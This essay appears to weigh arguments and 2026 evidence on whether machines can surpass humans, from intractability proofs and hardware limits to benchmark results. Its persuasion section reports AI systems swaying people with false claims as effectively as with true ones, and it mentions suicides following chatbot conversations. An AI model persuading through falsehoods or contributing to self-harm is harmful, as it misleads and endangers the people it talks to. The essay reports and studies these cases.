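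The proof establishes only that for every tractable learning method there is some source of data it cannot learn from. It does not follow that no such method can learn from a particular source, such as human behaviour. Guerzhoy makes a similar point using a standard problem in logic, deciding whether a long formula can be made true by some choice of "true" and "false" for its parts. The problem is intractable in general, but easy for formulas in which every clause has only two terms.

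He also shows that the same proof would rule out things machines can already do. Only the name given to the data ties the proof to people. If "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, the proof would show that no machine can learn to label those photographs, which machines learned to do years ago. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

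The theorem by van Rooij and colleagues does not set a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task. They regard it as one because they gave Dr Ingenia better conditions than any real engineer has, including perfect data. But they also made her task harder by requiring success on every source of data.

A summary of a talk by van Rooij, published in Neerlandistiek (2024), an online magazine on Dutch language and literature, states the theorem more carefully. It describes the learning problem as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Knowledge about the problem often makes learning feasible. For example, engineers first succeeded with ImageNet with a type of network whose structure suits natural images. Guerzhoy allows that people may never find a structure that suits human behaviour, but nobody has proved that they can't.

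The proof does restrict the data in one way, by requiring that a computer be able to generate them quickly. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has treated this restriction as significant. Guerzhoy answers that it still allows data quite unlike human behaviour, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result.

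A defender of the objection might say that people can carry out any procedure, including that one, so human behaviour contains the hard cases too. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have small working memories and need pen and paper for long calculations. If the examples a machine learns from include those written steps, the learning problem may become much easier. If the examples leave out something essential, such as a secret code book, neither a machine nor another person can learn to predict the result.

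Guerzhoy does not claim to prove that human-level AI is possible. His reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the theorem, and van Rooij and her colleagues do not seem to have published an answer.

### What has already learned to behave like a person

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from the history of life. A physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language at the human level. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy thinks doubting the usual assumption that P does not equal NP would be more reasonable than believing in such a coincidence.

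Intractability describes how fast the work grows as a problem gets larger. Evolution produced brains of a particular size, and a method that is impractical for large problems can still work at that size. Evolution also did not learn from examples of human behaviour, so its success does not directly contradict the theorem. But it does count against concluding from the theorem that nothing could produce a human-like mind in a feasible amount of time.

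Children are a closer comparison. A child watches and listens to a limited number of people for a few years and learns to behave like them. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and her colleagues assume, then a child's brain is a learning method that succeeds on the kind of data Dr Ingenia has. Van Rooij and her colleagues could reply that evolution supplied most of what the child needs. That seems right, but then the task is to find a good starting point for learning, and the theorem does not show that this is infeasible.

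The standard that Dr Ingenia has to meet is so low that it also casts doubt on van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail it. Suppose the possible behaviours are all strings of 100 letters and spaces. There are about $10^{143}$ of them, and almost none are anything a person would write, so a language model that answers ordinary questions in sensible English does far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues expect the likeness to break down under rigorous testing and in more complicated situations, and it may. But the formula weights situations by how often they come up, so a program can be wrong in a vast number of possible situations and still meet the standard if it is right in most of those that people actually encounter.

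Finally, the theorem is about behaving like humans, which is different from outperforming them. Dr Ingenia's program succeeds in a situation only if it does something a person might do. A chess program that found a winning move no person would play would count as failing in that position.

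## Limits set by hardware, cost and diminishing returns

Some sceptics accept that a machine could in principle surpass people but expect progress to stop before anyone builds one. Chips might stop improving, or developers might run short of data, electricity or money. The claim that machines can surpass humans sets no date and requires only hardware that people can make and pay for, so these objections refute it only if progress stops permanently below the human level. A fifty-year delay would prove Vinge's forecast wrong, but the claim could still be true.

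### How much computing a brain does

Most participants at the 1992 workshop that Vinge described agreed that a mind could run on something other than living tissue, but they disagreed about how much hardware it would take. One minority thought the largest computers of the time were at most 1,000 times less powerful than the brain. Another suspected the gap was a factor of 10 billion. The majority accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years.

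Steady exponential growth would close even a ten-billion-fold gap. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades. At that rate, it takes 17 years to close a 1,000-fold gap and 57 years to close a ten-billion-fold one. A computer of fixed price would have caught up in 2009 on the low estimate and would catch up in 2049 on the high one.

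In 1993 Vinge thought the high estimate of the brain's computing power might mean the Singularity would never come, but only because he expected hardware to start levelling off in the early 2000s. Computing power per dollar kept rising, and in 2007 he told the magazine Reason only that high estimates could push the crossover "significantly further into the future".

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec based his figure on the retina. He judged that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the retina's visual processing. The brain is roughly 75,000 times as heavy as the retinal tissue that does this processing, so he scaled up to about $10^{14}$ instructions per second for the whole brain. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods of estimating the requirement and concluded that $10^{15}$ operations per second would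 more likely than not be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than $10^{21}$.

The fastest computers of 1992 managed between $10^{10}$ and $10^{11}$ operations per second, so the estimates of the two minorities at the workshop worked out to about $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ and $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ operations per second. A single Nvidia B200, which many AI developers use in 2026, can do about $2 \times 10^{15}$, more than Carlsmith's central figure. A cluster of 100,000 B200s can do $2 \times 10^{20}$, which is within the range given by the workshop's pessimists.

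These are peak figures for low-precision arithmetic, and real programs achieve much less. The cluster would also draw more than 100 megawatts, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. If the pessimists were right, running one human-level mind would take a large data centre, and hardly anyone would pay for that to replace one worker. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers a milder case, in which each remotely operated robot needs 10,000 high-end chips, and concedes that a story about AI systems running large numbers of robots would then fail. High running costs would keep such machines rare, but the claim that machines can surpass humans would be true if even one did.

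### Dettmers and Fu on the future of chips

The computer scientist Tim Dettmers, known for methods that let large AI models run with less memory, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that the growth in useful computing power is nearly over. His argument has four parts:

1. A chip has to move data as well as calculate. Smaller transistors make calculation much cheaper but help less with moving data, because distance matters. Most of a modern chip's area is already memory. Engineers could easily build a chip that did ten times $10^{18}$ operations per second, but memory could not supply it with data fast enough.
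2. Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, stopped improving in basic performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from one-off changes, such as faster memory and storing numbers in 16, then 8, then 4 bits. Few such changes remain, and improvements in how engineers connect the chips will run out in 2026 or 2027.
3. Steady improvement in AI takes exponentially growing resources. While chips improved exponentially, they cancelled out this cost. Now developers have to pay it in full, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".
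4. A superintelligence could not escape by improving itself, because it would face the same limits. The transformer, the design behind current language models, is already close to the physical optimum.

Suppose that each further step in ability takes ten times as much computing. If chips become ten times cheaper between steps, every step costs the same. If chips stop improving, the next step costs ten times as much and the one after it a hundred times as much. Dettmers is right that costs cannot keep rising like this for long. But whether progress stops short of human level depends on how many steps remain, which he does not estimate. A large industry could afford two more steps, but the tenth would cost ten billion times as much as a step costs today.

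His definition of general intelligence is also demanding because it includes physical work. He expects robots to have little impact because data from the physical world cost too much to collect and many of the remaining tasks aren't worth automating. His example of an unsolved problem with little economic value is sewing sleeves onto T-shirts. Low economic value is a reason to think nobody will bother to automate such tasks, but it isn't a physical limit.

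Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied a week later. Together AI, where he works on the low-level programs that run AI chips, summarised his main points in *Research POV* (2025). He argued that large training runs often use only about 20 per cent of the chips' theoretical capacity, and that systems answering users' requests often use less than 10 per cent. He added that current models don't yet reflect what the latest hardware can do, because developers trained them on older hardware and clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips had hardly come into use. Fu and Dettmers debated the question in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers again stressed the time chips spend moving data between memory and processor.

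Fu's point about wasted capacity is a good reply to the claim that progress is about to stop, but it does not remove the limit. Raising utilisation from 20 to 100 per cent would multiply the useful work by five. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year, so a fivefold gain equals roughly fourteen months of growth. The newer clusters would add more time, but they also cost more.

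Better chips are in any case only part of recent growth. Genewein and colleagues combine three yearly factors into "effective compute", which measures how much developers can do with their hardware:

$$1.5 \text{ (hardware)} \times 2.5 \text{ (investment)} \times 3 \text{ (algorithms)} = 11.25$$

They round this down to 10. If chips never improved again but the other two trends held, effective compute would still grow by a factor of 7.5 a year. If spending levelled off as well, better algorithms alone would increase it by a factor of 3 a year. Dettmers expects improvements in algorithms to run out too, but the brain is some evidence against that. It runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb and learns a language from far fewer words than any large language model, so there are better ways of learning than developers currently use.

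### Data, energy and money

Language models learn mostly from text that people have written, and the supply is finite. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing at the recent rate. *Will scaling work*, an older essay, is written as a dialogue between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic argues that training a sufficiently capable model by scaling alone would take 100,000 times more data than exists, and that reusing text or adding pictures and video would not close the gap.

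Both estimates assume that machines will keep learning mainly by imitating human text. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by training systems on data the systems generate themselves by acting in simulations or the real world. This works best where a machine can check its own results, as AlphaZero could in the games it played. A lack of text could therefore slow progress much more in some abilities than in others. It is unlikely to permanently block any ability that people acquire, since people learn from less text.

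Whether electricity limits AI depends on how fast companies can build infrastructure. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* examines whether it is physically feasible to build a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, as OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, aims to do. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In late 2026 the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis forecast that data centres would add 50 gigawatts in 2027, which would bring the industry as a whole close to Altman's rate. It was less sure of 2028, when the biggest single risk to construction in the United States was a long freeze on permits in Texas, a political obstacle rather than a shortage of energy.

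The physical limit comes a little later. The world uses electricity at an average rate of roughly 3,300 gigawatts. If new data centres added 50 gigawatts of demand in 2027, and the amount added each year grew by a factor of 2.5, as investment has, those built by the end of 2031 would need nearly all of the electricity the world now uses. More efficient chips or new power stations would postpone that date, though probably not by many years.

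Spending faces a similar limit. If spending on AI hardware were 1 per cent of world output and grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would reach about 100 per cent in five years. The cost of chip factories is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could have paid for the last three years of investment by TSMC, which makes its chips. But even with enough factories, the size of the economy would still limit how long spending could grow at that rate.

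Spending and power use almost certainly cannot keep growing at recent rates far into the 2030s. Genewein and colleagues think effective compute might grow another thousandfold by the end of the decade without meeting a major obstacle, but they consider it just as possible that the current approach will reach its natural limits by then. After that, developers would still have the data centres they had built, but growth would have to come mainly from better algorithms, better chips and an expanding economy.

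Costs can also keep falling after spending levels off. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If chips stopped improving, as Dettmers expects, and algorithms alone cut the cost threefold a year, the cost would still fall to about $17,000 in ten years. So a machine that nobody can afford when it first becomes possible may be affordable soon afterwards.

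### When each improvement is harder than the last

Research may get harder even with plenty of hardware. In "Legacy Software Forever", one of Vinge's (2005) scenarios, the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware performance, so every tenfold increase in performance brings the same modest gain. Programmers can't manage the growing complexity, research in physics and materials makes little progress, and eventually hardware performance levels off too.

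The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, developed the most detailed case of this kind. His target is Good's intelligence explosion. He is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, and he does not claim that an explosion is physically impossible. He gives five reasons for doubting it:

- **The claim is extraordinary.** Very fast growth would have to last through many orders of magnitude, and so it needs unusually strong evidence. World population also grew at an accelerating rate for a time, and one famous model had it becoming infinite by 2026.
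- **Good ideas become harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
- **One bottleneck is enough.** Self-improvement can go no faster than its slowest part allows, just as a fast thinker still has to wait for experiments.
- **Physical constraints close off routes.** The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
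- **Intelligence grows more slowly than hardware.** The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

For his last point, Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reserves. In each field, exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in performance. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred. A linear rise in rating was also enough to take chess programs past every human player.

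Chalmers argued that small gains in design ability can have large effects, giving the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He seems right that the example shows little about what happens after many rounds of improvement.

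A standard model from the economics of research makes the disagreement more precise:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} R^{\lambda}$$

- $A$ is the level of the technology, here the ability of AI systems.
- $R$ is the research effort that goes into improving it.
- $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as $A$ rises.
- $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work.

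Now suppose that AI systems do the research, so that $R$ is proportional to $A$. With suitable units, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

and the proportional growth rate, $\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}$, is $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, this rate rises as the technology improves, and growth accelerates. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If $\lambda$ is smaller, the growth rate falls.

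Take a slowing case in which $\lambda$ is less than $\beta$ by one half. Then $dA/dt = \sqrt{A}$, and starting from $A = 1$ the solution is

$$A = \left(1 + \frac{t}{2}\right)^2$$

The table compares it with the exponential case and with one in which $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$ by one half.

| | Time to reach 4 | Time to reach 9 | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 1 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
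| Exponential | 1.39 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Slowing | 2 | 4 | 18 |

In the accelerating case, the technology level becomes infinite at time 2, which no real process can do. Bostrom's 2014 model has the same kind of curve. By Thorstad's account, intelligence in that model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The slowing case has no explosion, but it has no highest level either. The technology takes ten times as long to reach 100 as in the accelerating case, and it passes 10,000 at time 198. Diminishing returns alone delay progress without setting a ceiling, although a large enough $\beta$ could delay it beyond any timescale people care about.

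Thorstad's own evidence on chips allows a rough comparison of the two quantities. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, growing about three-million-fold overall. Keeping up that pace took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. In the model, this makes $\lambda$ about five times as large as $\beta$. Research effort had to rise by only about 14 per cent with each doubling. If better chips had automatically supplied that much extra research, growth would not have slowed.

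Research effort did not increase automatically. The industry had to hire people and build laboratories. The model's weakest assumption is that research effort rises in step with AI ability, since an AI system that reasons twice as well still has to wait for a factory to make its new chips. The figures also come from one unusually successful industry, and those for drug research would look much worse. They show that growth can accelerate even while ideas are getting harder to find, so the argument has to be about how fast they get harder to find.

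Research effort could also shrink. Suppose $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, so that progress each year depends only on effort, and funders halve the effort every year because the results disappoint them. Starting from $A = 1$ and $R = 1$, the technology level $A$ never rises above about 2.4. If human level were higher than that, machines would never reach it, even without a catastrophe, which would count against the claim that only a catastrophe could stop them. But this requires every later generation to stay uninterested, even as cheaper computers and discoveries in other fields make another attempt easier.

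### What no intelligence could do

Some limits would remain however intelligent machines became. Genewein and colleagues warn that even a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, and that nobody can be certain it could cure ageing or upload human brains. Some tasks are mathematically impossible. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong. Other problems are solvable in theory but would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. In chaotic systems such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow until long-range prediction fails.

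Physics also limits how fast anything can compute and how little energy it can use. *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, stresses that AI systems are physical objects and that these limits apply to any superintelligence. For example, signals cannot travel faster than light, and erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. But the brain is far from these limits. At that minimum energy, its 20 watts would be enough to erase nearly $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second. Even if each of Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ operations per second erased a thousand bits, the same power could support several thousand times as many operations. Nerve signals also travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light.

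None of these limits can lie below human level, because humans are subject to the same physics and, unless Lucas or Penrose was right, the same limits on computation. As Chalmers argued, it would be a strange coincidence if one lay exactly at human level. Dettmers, however, thinks human brains have reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support a larger brain in herself and her child. If he is right, that explains why evolution stopped where it did, but this limit does not apply to machines.

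In some tasks, however, people already perform as well as possible. Anyone who plays noughts and crosses carefully never loses, so the best machine can only draw. People and machines will both guess the toss of a fair coin correctly half the time. The claim that a machine could be better than the best person at every task is therefore false if taken literally, and has to allow for ties on such tasks.

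## Where machines have and have not surpassed people so far

By late 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical statements that people had failed to settle, and had out-argued champion debaters in writing. They forecast about as well as the best individual forecasters, but their original research was still poor. Each of these results depends on the test and on which people took part.

### Mathematics

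Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems for Epoch AI, and each has a definite answer that a computer can check. The hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research. When it appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of its problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and then solved the only remaining problem that no AI system had solved.

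The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set in June 2026. But even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect system could have scored 58 per cent, so the corrections explain little of the rise.

Open problems are a harder test because nobody knows the answer beforehand. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026, including a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones, "candidate refutations" of a widely believed conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical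 manuscripts.

The evidence for these results varies in strength. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and many of the manuscripts are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This leaves little room for error, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians intended. A candidate refutation is not established until experts have checked it.

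If the proofs hold up, machines have settled conjectures that no person had managed to settle. This doesn't make them better at every part of mathematics, because people posed these conjectures and decided that they were important, and no test compares machines with mathematicians at those tasks.

### Learning an unfamiliar environment

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn a new task without instructions. The player enters a small game and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent.

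In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two scores for the model from the same day in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information the model retains during a long game.

The lower score is the right one for comparing models. The higher one seems fair for judging what machines can do, since a machine can include its supporting software, just as a person might reasonably take notes. It is unclear whether OpenAI's features would work as well in a very different environment. If engineers had to redesign them each time, people would be doing part of the learning. Because people already solve every game, even a perfect score mostly shows that a machine has caught up with them.

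### Software and original research

AI systems can now complete very large programming jobs. Genewein and colleagues give the example of an AI system that translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Bun had 500,000 lines of code, so a programmer who translated 500 lines every working day would need about four years. In another case, a system found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafted repairs for them.

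Translating a program suits a machine particularly well because it can run the old and new versions side by side and see whether they behave the same. Research offers no such check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on research using the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The study gave each question to an agent, an AI system that plans and carries out long tasks by itself, built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for experiments, and web access. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents had written.

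The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the original authors, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked other AI systems for criticism dozens of times and never received a recommendation to accept, but they mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. They finished with time left and more than half of their model budget unspent.

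Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Still, two papers are a small sample, and more capable models have come out since. The reviewers knew a machine had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two members of the team, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, had argued publicly that AI is a "normal technology", so the result suited their view. The low marks and the similar failures in the second run make it unlikely that bias explains everything.

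AI-written papers have done better with ordinary reviewers. Intology, an AI company, reported that a major conference on language technology had accepted a paper by its system Zochi in 2025, although people helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues put little weight on such cases, because a company can submit many papers and announce only the successes. Reviewers' decisions are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

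Most people could not have written either of the rejected papers, so the agents are probably better at research than a typical person, but not better than a trained one.

### Forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans who work in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They reasoned that much of the error in these tasks comes from chance and nobody can remove it, so trained people are already close to the best possible performance.

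Professional forecasters scored higher than AI systems in four consecutive quarterly contests on the forecasting website Metaculus up to mid-2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) announced that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

By July the gap had nearly closed on another test, ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Its organisers reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. In September, for the first time, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. Others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan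 Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, objected to the July result in *Not So Fast*. The company pointed out that the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, working largely alone and hardly updating them, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. The institute had itself warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

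Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying prediction markets, where people bet on events. For some questions, ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price, and one earlier model's forecasts had matched those prices almost perfectly. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether entrants improved on the prices. Of 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none, including the superforecasters, reliably did better. ForecastBench therefore cannot show on these questions that AI systems or superforecasters have any skill beyond reading the price.

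A different weakness of the Metaculus Cup is that its human competitors are whoever chooses to enter. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies called such contests "exhibition results", though he also thought AI had come close to skilled human forecasters within a year.

Taken literally, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. AI systems now match good individual forecasters but have not clearly beaten a team of them, and much of the evidence is not about geopolitics. The best recent evidence on elections compares human forecasters with a prediction market and does not include an AI system. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that, the day before the American elections of November 2026, superforecasters' predictions for 16 Senate races were more accurate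 than Polymarket's prices. Sixteen races on one day is a small sample, but the result suggests that skilled people can still improve on a market price.

Whether a machine could ever forecast far better than the best people depends on how much room for improvement they leave. Scott Alexander tried to estimate this in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, using a scale on which an average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster 100. He put the best AI forecaster at about 30, professional superforecasters at 35, and the best human team at 40 to 50. Several of these numbers are guesses, but if they are roughly right, professional superforecasters are not at the limit, because the best human team beats them.

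He then compared forecasting with other fields to guess where AI might stop, and got scores between 56 and 85. If the market gave an event a 50 per cent chance and it then happened, forecasters with those scores would on average have given it only 54 to 62 per cent. A machine could therefore beat every person at forecasting without coming close to certainty, and the dispute would depend on what counts as "meaningfully" better.

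### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion, from four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. In the main experiment, people rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, had paid time to prepare, and could win up to £1,000.

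The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI systems seem to have won mostly by writing more. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The debaters then practised against the AI, which reduced the gap but did not close it. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the practised debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

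The AI's advantage also shrank over time. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. The human persuaders were strangers writing messages, so the experiments do not show that a machine would be more persuasive than a trusted friend, or a good salesman in person.

None of this tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about getting people to act against their own self-interest. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest in their last experiment, which let people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI system raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test of this kind, with £20 at stake, because people often give to charity willingly.

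That objection is reasonable, but the results count against their explanation, because human slowness mattered a great deal in these experiments. They thought it matters in chess but in few other real tasks, and they chose persuasion as an example of a task in which people are near the limit.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argued that events were already falsifying both predictions, on forecasting and on persuasion. This was premature for forecasting, because by its own figures superforecasters still led by about 20 per cent. On persuasion, it cited suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. Those cases suggest that a machine can contribute to serious harm, but not that it persuades better than a person would, since people have also talked others into suicide.

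The critic's stronger point, made by Narayanan and Kapoor, is that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. Under that comparison, any improvement in AI also helps the people, so a machine could hardly ever surpass them. The DeepMind standard avoids the problem by limiting its human experts to the technology of 2010.

### Whether the scores can be trusted

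In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that test scores greatly overstate what AI can do. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems on which the best reported scores were near 80 per cent. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, presumably because the solutions were public and were in the training data.

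Landgrebe and Smith use both findings against the scores, but memorised solutions raise scores, while tests that reject correct solutions lower them. The systems' true ability could therefore have been higher or lower than their scores. About 82 of the 138 problems were flawed. If no correct solution could pass on any of them, a system that had not memorised solutions could not have scored above about 84 per cent on the full benchmark.

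Landgrebe and Smith have other strong evidence that models memorise test questions. Some models could fill in a wrong answer that researchers had deleted from a multiple-choice question, which is hard to do without having seen the question before. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses private code to prevent memorising, leading models at first solved only about 23 per cent of the problems, though Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that these problems were also harder.

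The objection that machines memorised the answers largely does not apply to the results in mathematics, forecasting and persuasion. Memorised answers cannot explain success on an open problem or winning a contest to forecast future events, because nobody knew the answers yet. They also cannot explain changing a stranger's mind in a live conversation.

The forecasting results also count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on material absent from their training data. They expect tests with constantly renewed data to confirm this prediction. A live forecasting contest is such a test, and by September machines were winning one. Landgrebe and Smith might answer that forecasters only have to give a probability, which is much less demanding than coping with whatever happens next.

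They accept that flawed tests cannot prove their own thesis, since a test's failure to measure something does not show that the thing is absent. Kapoor and several co-authors were more moderate in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025). They expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests by 2028 but to keep failing at routine real-world tasks until at least 2029, because of rare and unusual errors. Results on FrontierMath Tier 4 fit the first half of that forecast, and the rejected research papers are consistent with the second, though research is hardly routine.

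### Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams

In his 2007 talk, Vinge used the name "Age of Failed Dreams" for a future in which the Singularity never comes because people never work out the software. He had in mind billion-dollar systems for the FBI, the American tax authority and air traffic control that never worked. His notes list the symptoms of such a future, which can be compared with what has happened since.

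| Symptom | Record to late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only software engineers can create software | Largely absent. AI systems write a great deal of code, but engineers still direct and check much of it. |
| Projects that exploit new hardware fail more and more spectacularly | Absent. The largest such projects train AI models, and the models have kept improving. |
| Organisations abandon projects that no amount of money can save | Present, as it was in 2007. |
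| Large automation projects fail disastrously | Present in a mild form. Landgrebe and Smith blame outages at Amazon in March 2026 on AI-written code. |
| Demand for advanced hardware falls | The opposite. Investment has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. |
| Hardware and the research behind it stagnate | Disputed. Computing power per dollar has kept rising on the long-run trend, but Dettmers thinks the important gains are over. |
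| Huge databases exist without software to exploit them | The opposite. Language models learn from enormous collections of text. |
| AI as capable as people never arrives, and neither do machines that build things atom by atom | Undecided for AI. The atom-by-atom machines do not exist. |

In Vinge's scenario, most of the symptoms would follow from one another. Software would fail, so nobody would need better chips, manufacturers would stop improving them, and research would eventually end. That sequence has not begun, because AI developers found a use for all the computing power they could buy. If Dettmers is right about chips, hardware is stalling because of physical limits, not the lack of customers that Vinge's scenario depended on.

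The comparison can't rule out Vinge's scenario, because he set it around 2040 and demand for chips could still collapse if AI earned much less than investors expect. But the scenario assumes that people never figure out how to "do the software", as his notes put it. That looks less likely now, because developers have got much further than they do in the scenario by training systems on examples instead of designing them piece by piece.

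### Where people still lead

The research test suggests that people are still better at judging whether an idea is worth pursuing and when to abandon an approach. Kirgis and colleagues have so far tested only one generation of models, so the test can't yet show a trend. They plan to repeat it with newer models.

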